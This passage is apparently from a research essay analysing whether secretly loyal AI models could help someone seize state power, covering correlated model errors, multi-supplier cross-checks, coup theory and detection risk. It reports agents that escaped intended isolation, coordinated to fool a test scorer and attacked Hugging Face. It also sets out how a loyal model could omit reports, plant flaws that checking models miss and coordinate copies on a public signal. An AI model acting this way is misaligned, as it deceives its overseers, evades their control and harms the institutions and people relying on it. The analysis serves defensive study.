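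These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the model delivers every institution. With the permissions most offices give AI today, people would still have to cooperate. If the compromised model had a one-half chance of delivering each institution, the conspirator's overall chance would be 0.01 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.0003, which is still about 30 times the chance of suborning the institutions one by one. If it had a one-quarter chance of delivering each, the advantage would disappear. A shared model could therefore be very dangerous without fully controlling any institution, but slanted advice that changes one decision in 20 would not be enough.

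The example also overstates the difficulty of an ordinary coup, because officers, judges and civil servants follow the same news, and a lost war or a popular general may win over several institutions at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the attempt coincides with a national crisis, in which each institution has an even chance of giving way. The conspirator's chance of getting all five without any AI rises to about 0.06%. With these numbers, the shared model multiplies his chances by about 16 rather than by a thousand.

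### Monoculture

In 2003 the computer security expert Dan Geer and several colleagues warned that so many organisations ran Microsoft's software that a single attack could hit most of them at once. They compared this to a monoculture, a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy it. The CrowdStrike crash later hit many organisations at once, though by accident.

According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea for algorithmic decisions in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation using it and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would. For example, if every bank buys the most accurate credit model, an applicant it wrongly scores too low can't get a loan anywhere.

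*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring at up to 20 firms, each of which used a language model to rank real CVs and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error.

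#### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of one model add little independent judgment. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors were so similar that the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. A treasury that uses the same model to make and check payments therefore gets little protection from the checks, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

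Models from different companies also share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a harder test with 349 models and usually ten options, the models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs, so better models may not be better at catching each other's mistakes.

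The pattern also appears in newer models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They asked each question five times and adjusted for how often other models gave each wrong answer. They also measured how similar two models' writing was in structure by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their answers together. Shared errors exceeded chance by 0.167 among the most similar pairs and by 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A buyer who picks dissimilar models might therefore avoid perhaps half of the excess, though the study found an association and did not test whether choosing models this way reduces shared errors.

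Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make a program more reliable, they sometimes have several teams write it separately, then use the output that most versions agree on. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and separate teams tended to make mistakes on the same ones.

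Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a similar test with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

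Some measurements exaggerate the problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But when something happens that everyone reasonably thought unlikely, every forecast misses in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 comes from the outcomes. The three models are also old.

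*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Two students who both fail a very hard question have not necessarily copied from each other. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between models on two large leaderboards shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The result also depended on which models they compared. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, those models looked almost unrelated, because any question that all of them failed just looked hard. The similarity appeared only when Jo and colleagues added other companies' models.

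This dispute matters for understanding why models agree, but less for someone who wants one model to check another. If both models miss the same forged invoice, the reason makes little difference to the treasury, whether it was similar training or a very good forgery.

However, all of these studies measure honest mistakes. Two companies' models might both misread a difficult law without either being loyal to anyone, and a secret loyalty in one would not automatically appear in the other. The correlations are evidence about how well a second company's model would catch a disloyal one, but they provide almost no evidence about how many models are likely to be disloyal.

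### How copies could choose the same moment

Copies with the same secret loyalty would not necessarily act at the same time, because each copy has its own instructions and documents, and some may run an older version of the model. In the forecasting experiment, the researchers told some copies to bet against the truth, and these copies' errors tended to be the opposite of the honest copies' errors, even though all the copies had identical weights.

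If each loyal copy chose its own moment to act, the treasury's might act weeks before the army's, and their principal would lose the advantage of surprise. He could avoid this by training the model to act on a public signal, such as his declaring a state of emergency on television. Every copy with access to the news could then respond within the hour without contacting the others. But the copies would have much less discretion about timing. A copy on an isolated network might get the news too late, and one running a version from before the tampering would do nothing. The signal would also give investigators a way to test the model, by showing it a fake declaration.

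Copies might coordinate without a signal by predicting each other. A human conspirator has to guess whether a colleague will lose his nerve, but a copy can predict another copy by working out what it would do in the same position, because both have the same weights. This would work badly whenever the other copy knew something the first did not, such as the date of an audit. It is also speculative, because the experiments described so far tested secretly loyal models in separate conversations and gave them nothing to coordinate.

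### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents coordinated without anyone planning it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had been given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used.

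*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The investigation was done for METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and got deep into its systems.

The agents organised themselves quickly. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and a new set of agents had built another by the evening of the 8th. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others developed rules for putting work on hold or vetoing it. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because they were the same or similar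 models doing similar work. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents also sometimes coordinated badly. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others set off false alarms, and one accidentally gave an order in another agent's name. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the attack malicious, but this was rare, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part.

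The incident is only indirect evidence about a power grab because it involved no hidden principal. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had similar tasks, the same obstacle and a shared place to write. A copy summarising bills for a senator and another keeping the navy's stock records would have none of these unless their loyalty or a shared network provided them. The agents also left a long written record, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. A coup might need only two days, but copies that had to hide their loyalty for years beforehand could not rely on 70,000 messages.

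The details are also somewhat uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The investigators found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

Even so, the incident makes it harder to assume that copies will stay separate because their operators meant them to. The fourth premise is reasonable if it claims a little less:

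Copies of one model have the same faults, and could probably act at the same time if they shared a signal or communication channel.

### Several suppliers

The obvious defense is to avoid depending on one model, and Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This should work better against secret loyalties than against accidental errors. Similar training can lead two companies' models to the same error, but a model becomes loyal to a particular general only if someone makes it so. A conspirator who had tampered with one company's model would have to do it again at a second company with different staff and security. If he failed, analysts could use the second model to check the first. When the disloyal model left the general's night-time meetings out of a summary, the other would probably include them, and an analyst who compared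 the two would have a reason to investigate.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, one company supplies two of the five institutions and another supplies the other three. The conspirator has a 0.01 chance of compromising each company's model, and the two attempts are independent. His chance of getting all five institutions falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but his chance of getting at least some of them rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, because he now has two models to attack.

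| Arrangement | Chance that all five fall | Chance that at least one falls |
|---|---|---|
| No shared model, 0.1 for each institution | 0.00001 | About 0.41 |
| One supplier | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.0001 | About 0.02 |
| Two suppliers, where compromising one gives a one-in-five chance of the other | 0.002 | About 0.018 |

A second supplier is therefore an excellent defence against a conspirator who needs every institution, but it could slightly help one who needs only the army. The protection also depends on which institutions share a supplier. If a government bought one model for all its armed forces and another for its tax offices, the second supplier would add very little protection against a military coup.

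The table also assumes that each institution uses only one company's model. If every institution ran both models on the same work and a person investigated each disagreement, the conspirator would need to control both models to be sure of controlling even one institution. Running both would cost about twice as much, and honest models disagree often enough that tired officials might stop investigating.

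If an office settles disagreements among its models by majority vote, the majority can overrule the one model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was correct on 98.4%. If only one model's output mentions that a general is meeting his regimental commanders at night, someone should read the original reports, even if 14 other models left it out.

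#### When suppliers fail together

Models from different companies may not be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. A rival company might well collect the same poisoned public code that corrupts the coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. Its filters could remove the poison, or its training might make it harmless, but the risks to the two models would no longer be independent. As the last row of the table shows, if compromising one model gives the conspirator even a one-in-five chance of compromising the other, he is 20 times as likely to reach all five institutions as he would be with independent suppliers.

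The buyer can also be a common cause, because an official who can pressure one AI company can also pressure its competitors, and might get the same favourable treatment from all of them. Sound models from different companies can still all mislead a government if they read the same doctored database.

A secretly loyal model could also exploit the mistakes that honest models share. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader tends to accept a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. A secretly loyal coding agent that understood this could plant the kind of flaw that competing models also overlook. This would limit what it could sabotage, so having a second model review its code would still help, but much less than it would against an agent that planted unusual flaws.

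Cross-checking also needs at least two companies with models of roughly equal ability. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, the leading company may improve its models much faster than its rivals can. A government might then have to rely on one company for its hardest and most sensitive work, or have a weaker model check results it can't fully follow.

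## What seizing power requires

The fifth premise is that seizing power takes action in several institutions, and normally the cooperation of many people. Even if a conspirator got past all the second suppliers and cross-checks, and one model served him in the army, the police, the treasury, the courts and the legislature, he would not yet rule the country. Soldiers would still have to obey him, or at least stay in their barracks, and officials would have to keep working once he was in charge. How far he got would depend on how much of that cooperation his model could replace.

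### Why soldiers change sides

In *Coup d'État*, the strategist Edward Luttwak treats a coup as the use of part of the state against the rest. Plotters win over a few existing units and offices, rather than raising their own army as revolutionaries do, and use them to cut the government off from everything else it controls. Luttwak calls guns "an aid to persuasion". Coups rarely succeed if the plotters shoot much, and they fail completely if a civil war breaks out. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Luttwak puts most weight on secrecy, speed and tactical skill, and assumes that the more competent side will usually win.

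The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup is less a battle than a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what that will be. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive.

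A hypothetical colonel would lose 10 points, representing prison or worse, if he ended up on the losing side of a coup. He mildly prefers the present government and gains 2 points if he backs it and it survives. Let *p* be his estimate of the coup's chance of success. Joining the coup is worth −10(1 − *p*) to him, and staying loyal is worth −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Joining is better once *p* passes 12/22, or about 55%. He will therefore help overthrow a government he prefers once he thinks the coup is slightly more likely than not to succeed. When he joins, the other colonels raise their own estimates.

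This is why plotters try to look as if they have already won. They seize a broadcaster and announce that the army is behind them. Singh thinks they waste their airtime if they explain why their cause is just. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report on coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described another of Singh's examples to Filan. The plotters call the army's senior commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support.

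The method can also work against the plotters. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. All the high-level officers supported them, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. But Boris Yeltsin's camp convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, and they called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

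Singh probably goes too far in concluding that ideology doesn't matter. In Ghana in 1967, plotters got control of the news and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but mid-level officers loyal to the government then arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge reasonably treats this as loyalty beating messaging. The colonel's calculation allows for such loyalty. If standing by a surviving government were worth 30 points to him instead of 2, he would join the coup only if he put its chance of success above 80%.

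### Rank and success

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Singh counts 238 successes in 471 attempts and finds that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. He sorts plotters into generals at the top, majors and colonels in the middle, and captains, sergeants and enlisted men at the bottom.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) divides coup plotters slightly differently for the years 1950 to 2017. Its "elite officers" already hold political power, for example as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a ruling junta. All other military plotters are "combat officers". Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their 191 attempts, and combat officers in 29% of their 286. The division depends on political position more than rank, so Gamal Abdel Nasser, a colonel in Egypt's junta, counts as an elite officer in his 1954 removal of General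 Naguib.

Singh argues that this is because people believe a general who says the army is behind him. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, objects that a higher rank may just bring more firepower. That is possible, but majors and colonels directly command the fighting units, so generals have no obvious advantage in weapons unless the colonels obey them. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, holds that the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rate, which also counts against Sutton's reading.

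Capozza points out that plotters choose when to move, and they wait until their prospects seem to justify the risk of execution. Captains with a 2% chance of success mostly don't try and so never enter the data, which means these rates don't imply that a captain picked at random has a 29% chance of taking over his country. For the same reason, a tool that made coups easier might hardly change the success rate, because people who would not have tried before would start to.

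The record also comes largely from poorer countries. Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of the states in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt, as did 67% of those in Latin America and 50% of those in Asia, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Inkstick Media's *When Putsch Comes to Shove* reports that Singh later named low economic development and a recent history of successful coups among the factors that make a country vulnerable. The figures on AI deployment, however, come almost entirely from the United States, where soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their comrades. An American plotter therefore faces colonels who have something like the 80% threshold and start with an estimate near zero.

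### Help from a few and inaction from the rest

The premise speaks of "many people", which overstates how many have to help. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, as Forethought notes, when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson explained to Filan how this can happen even if most soldiers prefer the old government. A tenth of the army storms the important buildings, silences the main commanders and announces its victory. The other soldiers can't safely ask one another what they think, so each sees only that nobody is resisting. The premise should therefore read:

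> 5. Seizing power takes active help from a few well-placed people, and inaction from most of those who could stop them.

This version supports the argument about AI in one way, because making people do nothing is easier than making them fight. A model that delays a warning by six hours might keep a brigade loyal to the government in its barracks. But this version also shows how much the argument leaves out, since somebody still has to storm the buildings.

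In Capozza's model, a participant's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power. Numbers alone add nothing, so how widely a secretly loyal AI is deployed matters less than where it is deployed. Ten thousand copies that shorten emails in ministries might count for less than one copy that relays orders to the capital's garrison.

Some power grabs don't need troops. Powell and Thyne (2011) count coups by any member of the state elite, civilian or military. A head of state can also gradually remove the limits on his own office by filling the courts with loyal judges, getting his supporters into the legislature and having them change the law. Davidson's example of such an "executive coup" is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A president who works this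 way needs the help of many judges, legislators and officials over many years, and any of them may refuse.

### What a plotter needs

| Need | Passive access | Loyal AI with today's permissions | Loyal AI under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing opponents' plans | Yes, if they use the compromised product | Yes, if the principal can get at what the model reads | Yes |
| Hiding his own plans | Only a warning that someone suspects him | Partly, by leaving reports out of summaries | Largely, since he needs few human recruits |
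| Immobilising loyal forces | No, unless he can blackmail a commander | Some delay and confusion | Yes, where AI runs the units |
| Commanding enough force | No | No | Yes, if AI controls the weapons |
| Making success look certain | Only knowledge of who is wavering | Partly, where officers rely on one model for news | Yes, and fewer people need convincing |
| Running the state afterwards | No | Help with paperwork, if officials stay at work | Yes, if AI can do the work of those who refuse |

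"Full automation" means that AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and most other workers, and that the state uses it to do that work.

Passive access is most useful before the coup. A plotter who reads the defence minister's messages can pick a night when the minister is abroad and drop a recruit the police have begun to watch. During the coup, he may learn that a brigade loyal to the government is about to move, but he still needs someone to stop it.

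A secretly loyal model with today's permissions might be surprisingly good at making a coup's success look certain. Forethought describes an imagined coup in which most military staff rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few officers hack it, and it tells everyone at the same moment that the army broadly supports the coup and that the matter is settled. A secretly loyal model could do this without being hacked. Two colonels who phoned each other to compare notes would find that they had heard the same thing, and each would become more confident in it even though both reports came from the same AI.

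But officers have other sources of information, and a plotter can't silence them all. Luttwak writes in the revised edition of *Coup d'État* that seizing "the radio station" no longer achieves much, because even a very small country may have a dozen and broadcasting matters less than social media. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a newspaper, but they failed to kill President Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and it collapsed. An AI adviser that declared the coup a success while Erdoğan was speaking live would have convinced few people.

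The model might help more if it only had to create doubt. A colonel who hears that the coup has won and then sees the president on his phone screen may decide to wait an hour before he acts. That could be enough time if the plotters have troops, but without troops they only postpone his response.

Force is the one requirement that neither passive access nor today's AI can supply. A model that plans strikes or files reports could perhaps pass a false order to a regiment, but soldiers would have to carry it out, and a commander would normally telephone to confirm an order to arrest the cabinet.

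### Secrets as a weapon

Someone who learns a secret can use it for blackmail as well as for information. This is the strongest reason to think that reading alone could bring someone to power.

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI, under that and earlier names, from 1924 until his death in 1972. His agents tapped telephones and gathered reports on the private lives of politicians, and he kept some of the most damaging files in his own office. He rarely had to threaten anyone openly. If a friendly agent told a senator that the Bureau had come across a story about him and would keep it quiet, the senator could infer the threat. Eight presidents left Hoover in his post. It is hard to say how many did so out of fear, since he was also popular with the public and useful to them.

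The owner of a compromised product might use what it reveals to blackmail a general. If he learned that the commander of the capital's garrison takes bribes, he could threaten to expose the commander unless he was slow to answer his telephone on a certain night. That small request might decide a coup that needs inaction more than help. A secretly loyal model that reads personnel files and private mail would probably find far more material for blackmail than a codebreaker finds in diplomatic cables.

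Blackmail has limits. Some people have nothing to hide, and some refuse anyway. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life with an anonymous letter, which he took as a demand that he kill himself. He carried on with his work. Making a threat also reveals to the victim, who may report it, that someone knows his secret and wants something. If a plotter blackmails 20 officers and each has a one-in-ten chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

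Hoover's career shows a further limit. His files helped him keep thousands of agents, a large budget and a feared office for 48 years, but they never made him president. A clerk who stole the same files could have embarrassed a few senators and perhaps extorted money from them, but would have had no Bureau to protect him when one of them went to the police.

### When AI replaces soldiers and officials

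Forethought argues that AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay orders and workers can strike, but if AI could do all these jobs and obeyed the ruler, none of these people could stop him by refusing to cooperate. He also would not need to convince anyone that he would win, since a robot can't be afraid of ending up on the losing side.

Someone trying to seize power with secretly loyal AI would not need a fully automated army. Davidson told Filan that it could be enough for 10% of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% stayed inactive in a constitutional crisis. This is worrying because an honest engineer who doesn't want robots to take sides in politics might train them to do nothing when authorities disagree, which would prevent that 90% from resisting. Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that would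 partly avoid this problem. Autonomous weapons could never fire on people within their own country, except foreign invaders, but they could act against other AI systems there, including secretly loyal ones.

According to the April 2025 report, AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" before it notably increased the risk of coups. It would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Secret loyalties would matter only once armies and governments had deployed such systems. No army is known to have replaced its infantry with robots, but models have improved a great deal since the report, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 suggest that hacking is closer to the required level than robot soldiers are.

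#### People still hold the weapons

People still crew a country's tanks and run its ministries, which is a very good reason to doubt that a secretly loyal AI could seize power in 2026, and a fairly good one under partial automation. If AI flies an army's drones but people fuel, arm and repair them, the ground crews can end a coup within a day or two by stopping work. To succeed, the plotter must have every necessary task automated, have the support of the few people still involved, or finish before those people understand what they are serving.

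Forethought argues that competition will push people out of these jobs. A general who fears that a rival power will field faster machines has a strong reason to remove the people who slow down his own, and the danger of a coup may seem theoretical to him by comparison. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious at first but thinks a war could end that caution. It is probably right that people will be replaced, but its argument depends heavily on when the last crews would be gone, and it gives no date for that.

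#### Legitimacy

In February 1936, junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of the district. On the first day, some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the uprising and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. After that, nobody with influence could support the rebels. Orbach uses this case to argue against Singh, and the same objection applies to a plotter with a secretly loyal AI. The AI can leave a report out of a general's summary, but it is unlikely to make him disobey an emperor he considers divine.

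Legitimacy also matters after a coup. Davidson says a junta in Ghana gave power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule and the country could not function without those people. He adds that AI might one day do their work. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. A government funded by the output of AI companies could do the same.

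Legitimacy protects a country from a seizure of power as long as people do the work that keeps the country running. That protection weakens as machines take over the work, and legitimacy doesn't restrain the machines unless someone has trained them to take it into account.

According to Forethought, a ruler with enough loyal AI could replace even his closest allies. Allies who foresee this have a reason not to help him seize power, and a plotter who still needs ten human accomplices may struggle to convince them that he will keep needing them. Capozza makes a similar point about ordinary juntas, where officers may decide that a leader who purges too freely isn't worth joining.

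#### Rivals with AI of their own

Forethought concedes that if everyone had equally powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because groups could keep one another in check. A legislature with a good model, for example, could spot a legal trick in a presidential decree as fast as the president's model found it. Forethought is therefore most worried about a leading company or government that keeps the best systems to itself.

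Secret loyalty weakens this protection, because the rivals' AI may be secretly loyal to the plotter. If a model served the president honestly but covertly gave the opposition its second-best advice, both sides would think they had the same tool. The legislators would lose the argument about the decree and blame their lawyers rather than the AI.

#### Limits on command

Forethought proposes a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to do this is to have junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted to use many of them would have to go through human subordinates who could refuse. Another is to require several people to approve any order for a large group of weapons to act together, with more approvals for a bigger change of plan and perhaps a veto for a court.

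It is hard to say what share of the forces is enough to seize power. If a tenth can take a capital while the rest stand by, then limiting each commander to a tenth of the forces is far too lax. The limit would probably have to be a few per cent, and lower still for units stationed near the capital.

Such a rule works well against a president or general who gives his orders openly. It does little against a secret loyalty, since a secretly loyal weapon would appear to obey its captain until it obeyed someone else. Buying from several suppliers would help, and Forethought adds that the suppliers should not all depend on the same company's models for their own development work. It also wants an off-switch that people control and that works whether or not the model cooperates. An off-switch would be extremely useful if it worked, but whoever held it could also disable uncompromised forces, so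 choosing who holds it matters almost as much as choosing a general.

### Grades of power grab

Each outcome needs its own combination of breadth and actuation.

| Outcome | Breadth needed | Actuation needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Better information*: he knows what his opponents plan | One well-chosen institution may be enough | None |
| *Steered policy*: officials choose what he wants more often | The offices that prepare the decisions he cares about | Influence over text that people act on |
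| *Paralysed opponents*: those who could stop him fail to respond for hours or days | Most of the institutions that could respond, all at once | The ability to withhold, delay or disable |
| *Control of force*: troops or weapons carry out his orders | A fraction of the armed forces, if the rest stay inactive | Command of weapons, or of orders that soldiers obey unchecked |
| *Lasting rule*: he stays in power whether or not people cooperate | The armed forces, the administration and much of the economy | The ability to do the work of soldiers, officials and workers |

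Crypto AG's owners reached the top row in dozens of countries and stayed there. A secretly loyal model with today's permissions could plausibly reach the second row. If enough institutions relied on it and its copies acted together, it might also get partway to the third for a few hours.

In the table, outcomes that need more breadth do not always need more actuation. Paralysing a government takes more breadth than any other outcome except lasting rule, because a single court, newspaper or brigade that still works may be enough to rally the others. Taking control of force can require much less breadth but far more actuation. A principal with a model in every ministry but no weapons may therefore be further from power than one whose model runs only the drones around the capital.

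Paralyzing a government without using force also achieves little for the person who does it. If every ministry stopped working for a day and nobody took control by force, the government would be back the next morning. Someone else might even benefit, such as a general who had planned nothing but saw a chance to take power.

Steered policy is slower but may be more useful, because it can lead to the other outcomes. If slanted advice on promotions put a minister's friends in several of the commands around the capital over ten years, he would have the support of human officers with troops. He would then be in the position of the elite officers who succeed in three out of four attempts. This route doesn't require robot soldiers, but the principal must already have a place in the state and be able to wait ten years, and the model must stay in use or have successors with the same loyalty.

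Reading messages and taking action therefore help different people. Information, as with the rigged ciphers, increases the power of someone who already has some. Action can replace a power base, at least in principle, because the model itself does what followers would otherwise have to do. A general who commands the capital's garrison might gain a great deal from reading the president's messages. An engineer at an AI company who read the same messages would still have no garrison, unless it consisted of machines that were secretly loyal to him. If it consists of soldiers, his model can mislead and delay them, but he still needs a general's support.

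## How action raises the risk of discovery

If an AI adviser falsely tells a colonel that the army has joined a coup, he can reread the message the next morning and show it to an investigator. A codebreaker who reads the colonel's telegrams leaves him no such evidence. The main objection to treating secretly loyal AI as the larger danger is that, because its actions leave evidence, its principal may be able to use its greater reach for only a few days, while the owners of Crypto AG read other governments' messages for decades.

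### How Crypto AG's secret came out

Even reading messages carried some risk of discovery, and Crypto AG's secret leaked many times. Some customers found the weaknesses themselves. In June 1979 the Argentine navy discovered the flaw in the HC-500 series and summoned the firm's chief executive to Buenos Aires, according to Crypto Museum. He offered a repair that the NSA had designed. The navy accepted it, but was more interested in reading its neighbours' traffic and in getting the firm's promise not to warn them.

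In 1977 the firm's former head of research, evidently Peter Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken the machines it exported. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, the police consulted the army's signals office, which wanted to examine a suspect machine from abroad but did not get one until 1982. Even with an accurate tip from a senior insider and a machine to take apart, the office reported a year later that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though the machine's circuits did not match its user documentation.

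After the Berlin discotheque bombing in April 1986, President Reagan said the United States had irrefutable proof of Libya's guilt, according to the Indian news site The Wire. Any government with a Crypto AG machine might have wondered where that proof came from. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, one of the firm's leading salesmen, but Iran kept using the machines, and two years later codebreakers were still reading most of its messages.

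On 14 March 1992 Bühler flew to Tehran on a routine visit. Iran arrested him and held him for about nine months on charges that included spying, bribery and drinking alcohol. None of the charges concerned the machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over a murder in France. The BND paid his $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half. The firm dismissed Bühler in March 1993, although its owners would have preferred to keep him. A year later he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company.

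The Swiss police investigated again and in 1994 questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees and board members. Only two could describe any tampering, and the police closed the inquiry without establishing who owned the firm. GPDel found that Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported weak machines. The service kept this from its ministers and began to collect customer lists and technical details so that it could break the ciphers too.

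The Bühler affair helped drive out the BND, one of the firm's two owners. Crypto Museum calls the affair the turning point for the BND, while Dobson puts more weight on reunified Germany's growing closeness to European partners such as Italy and Greece, whose messages it was reading. The firm had also begun to need money. The CIA bought the German half and continued the operation.

In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun named an NSA cryptographer who had met Crypto AG's engineers in 1975. The company called the allegations "pure invention". In *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) thought the evidence was well laid out but wrote, "We don't know the truth here".

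In February 2020, a joint investigation by the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television confirmed that the CIA had owned Crypto AG, as DW reported in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The CIA had given up the company two years earlier. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), Schneier commented that people had long known about the rigged machines and that the documents were the new part.

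### Why customers stayed

A few customers escaped, as Syria did when Frutiger properly repaired its machines, but no leak ended the whole operation. Sales fell, but the decline began before Bühler's arrest, in the late 1980s, when more governments were making their own equipment and the world economy was weak.

Customers stayed partly because a deliberately weakened cipher looks much like a badly designed one. When Argentina learned after the Falklands war that its enemies had broken its systems, the firm sent Kjell Ove Widman, a mathematician who knew the secret. He told the Argentines that only their old-fashioned voice scramblers had failed, and they kept buying. When Chile threatened to switch to a competitor, Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that the NSA would back him up. Egypt did switch, but to an Austrian firm that the BND also controlled,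 according to Crypto Museum.

A supplier of a secretly loyal model could probably use similar excuses for a while, and a buyer who wants to leave has only a few other companies to choose from. If the model leaves a report out of a summary, the supplier can call it an ordinary mistake and promise that the next version will do better, but a forged order to a regiment would be much harder to explain.

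People who find a weak cipher may have a reason to keep quiet. The Argentine navy hoped to exploit such a flaw, and Swiss intelligence did so for years. An official who discovers that his ministry's model is secretly loyal to a general has much less to gain from silence, unless he supports the general. The model could act against him at any time, so he is likely to raise the alarm.

### The arithmetic of many small acts

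Suppose 1,000 offices each use one copy of a secretly loyal model, and each copy commits one covert act a week, such as delaying a payment or leaving a warning out of a briefing. Each act has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to discovery. After ten weeks the copies have committed 10,000 acts, and the chance that none has led to discovery is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 100 weeks and 100,000 acts, that chance falls to about 0.005%.

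Codebreakers read 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988. If each reading had carried a 1-in-10,000 risk of discovery, they would have had about a 15% chance of getting through the year unnoticed. Their actual odds were far better because the main risk came from what their governments did with the information, as when Reagan used intercepted messages in a speech about Libya.

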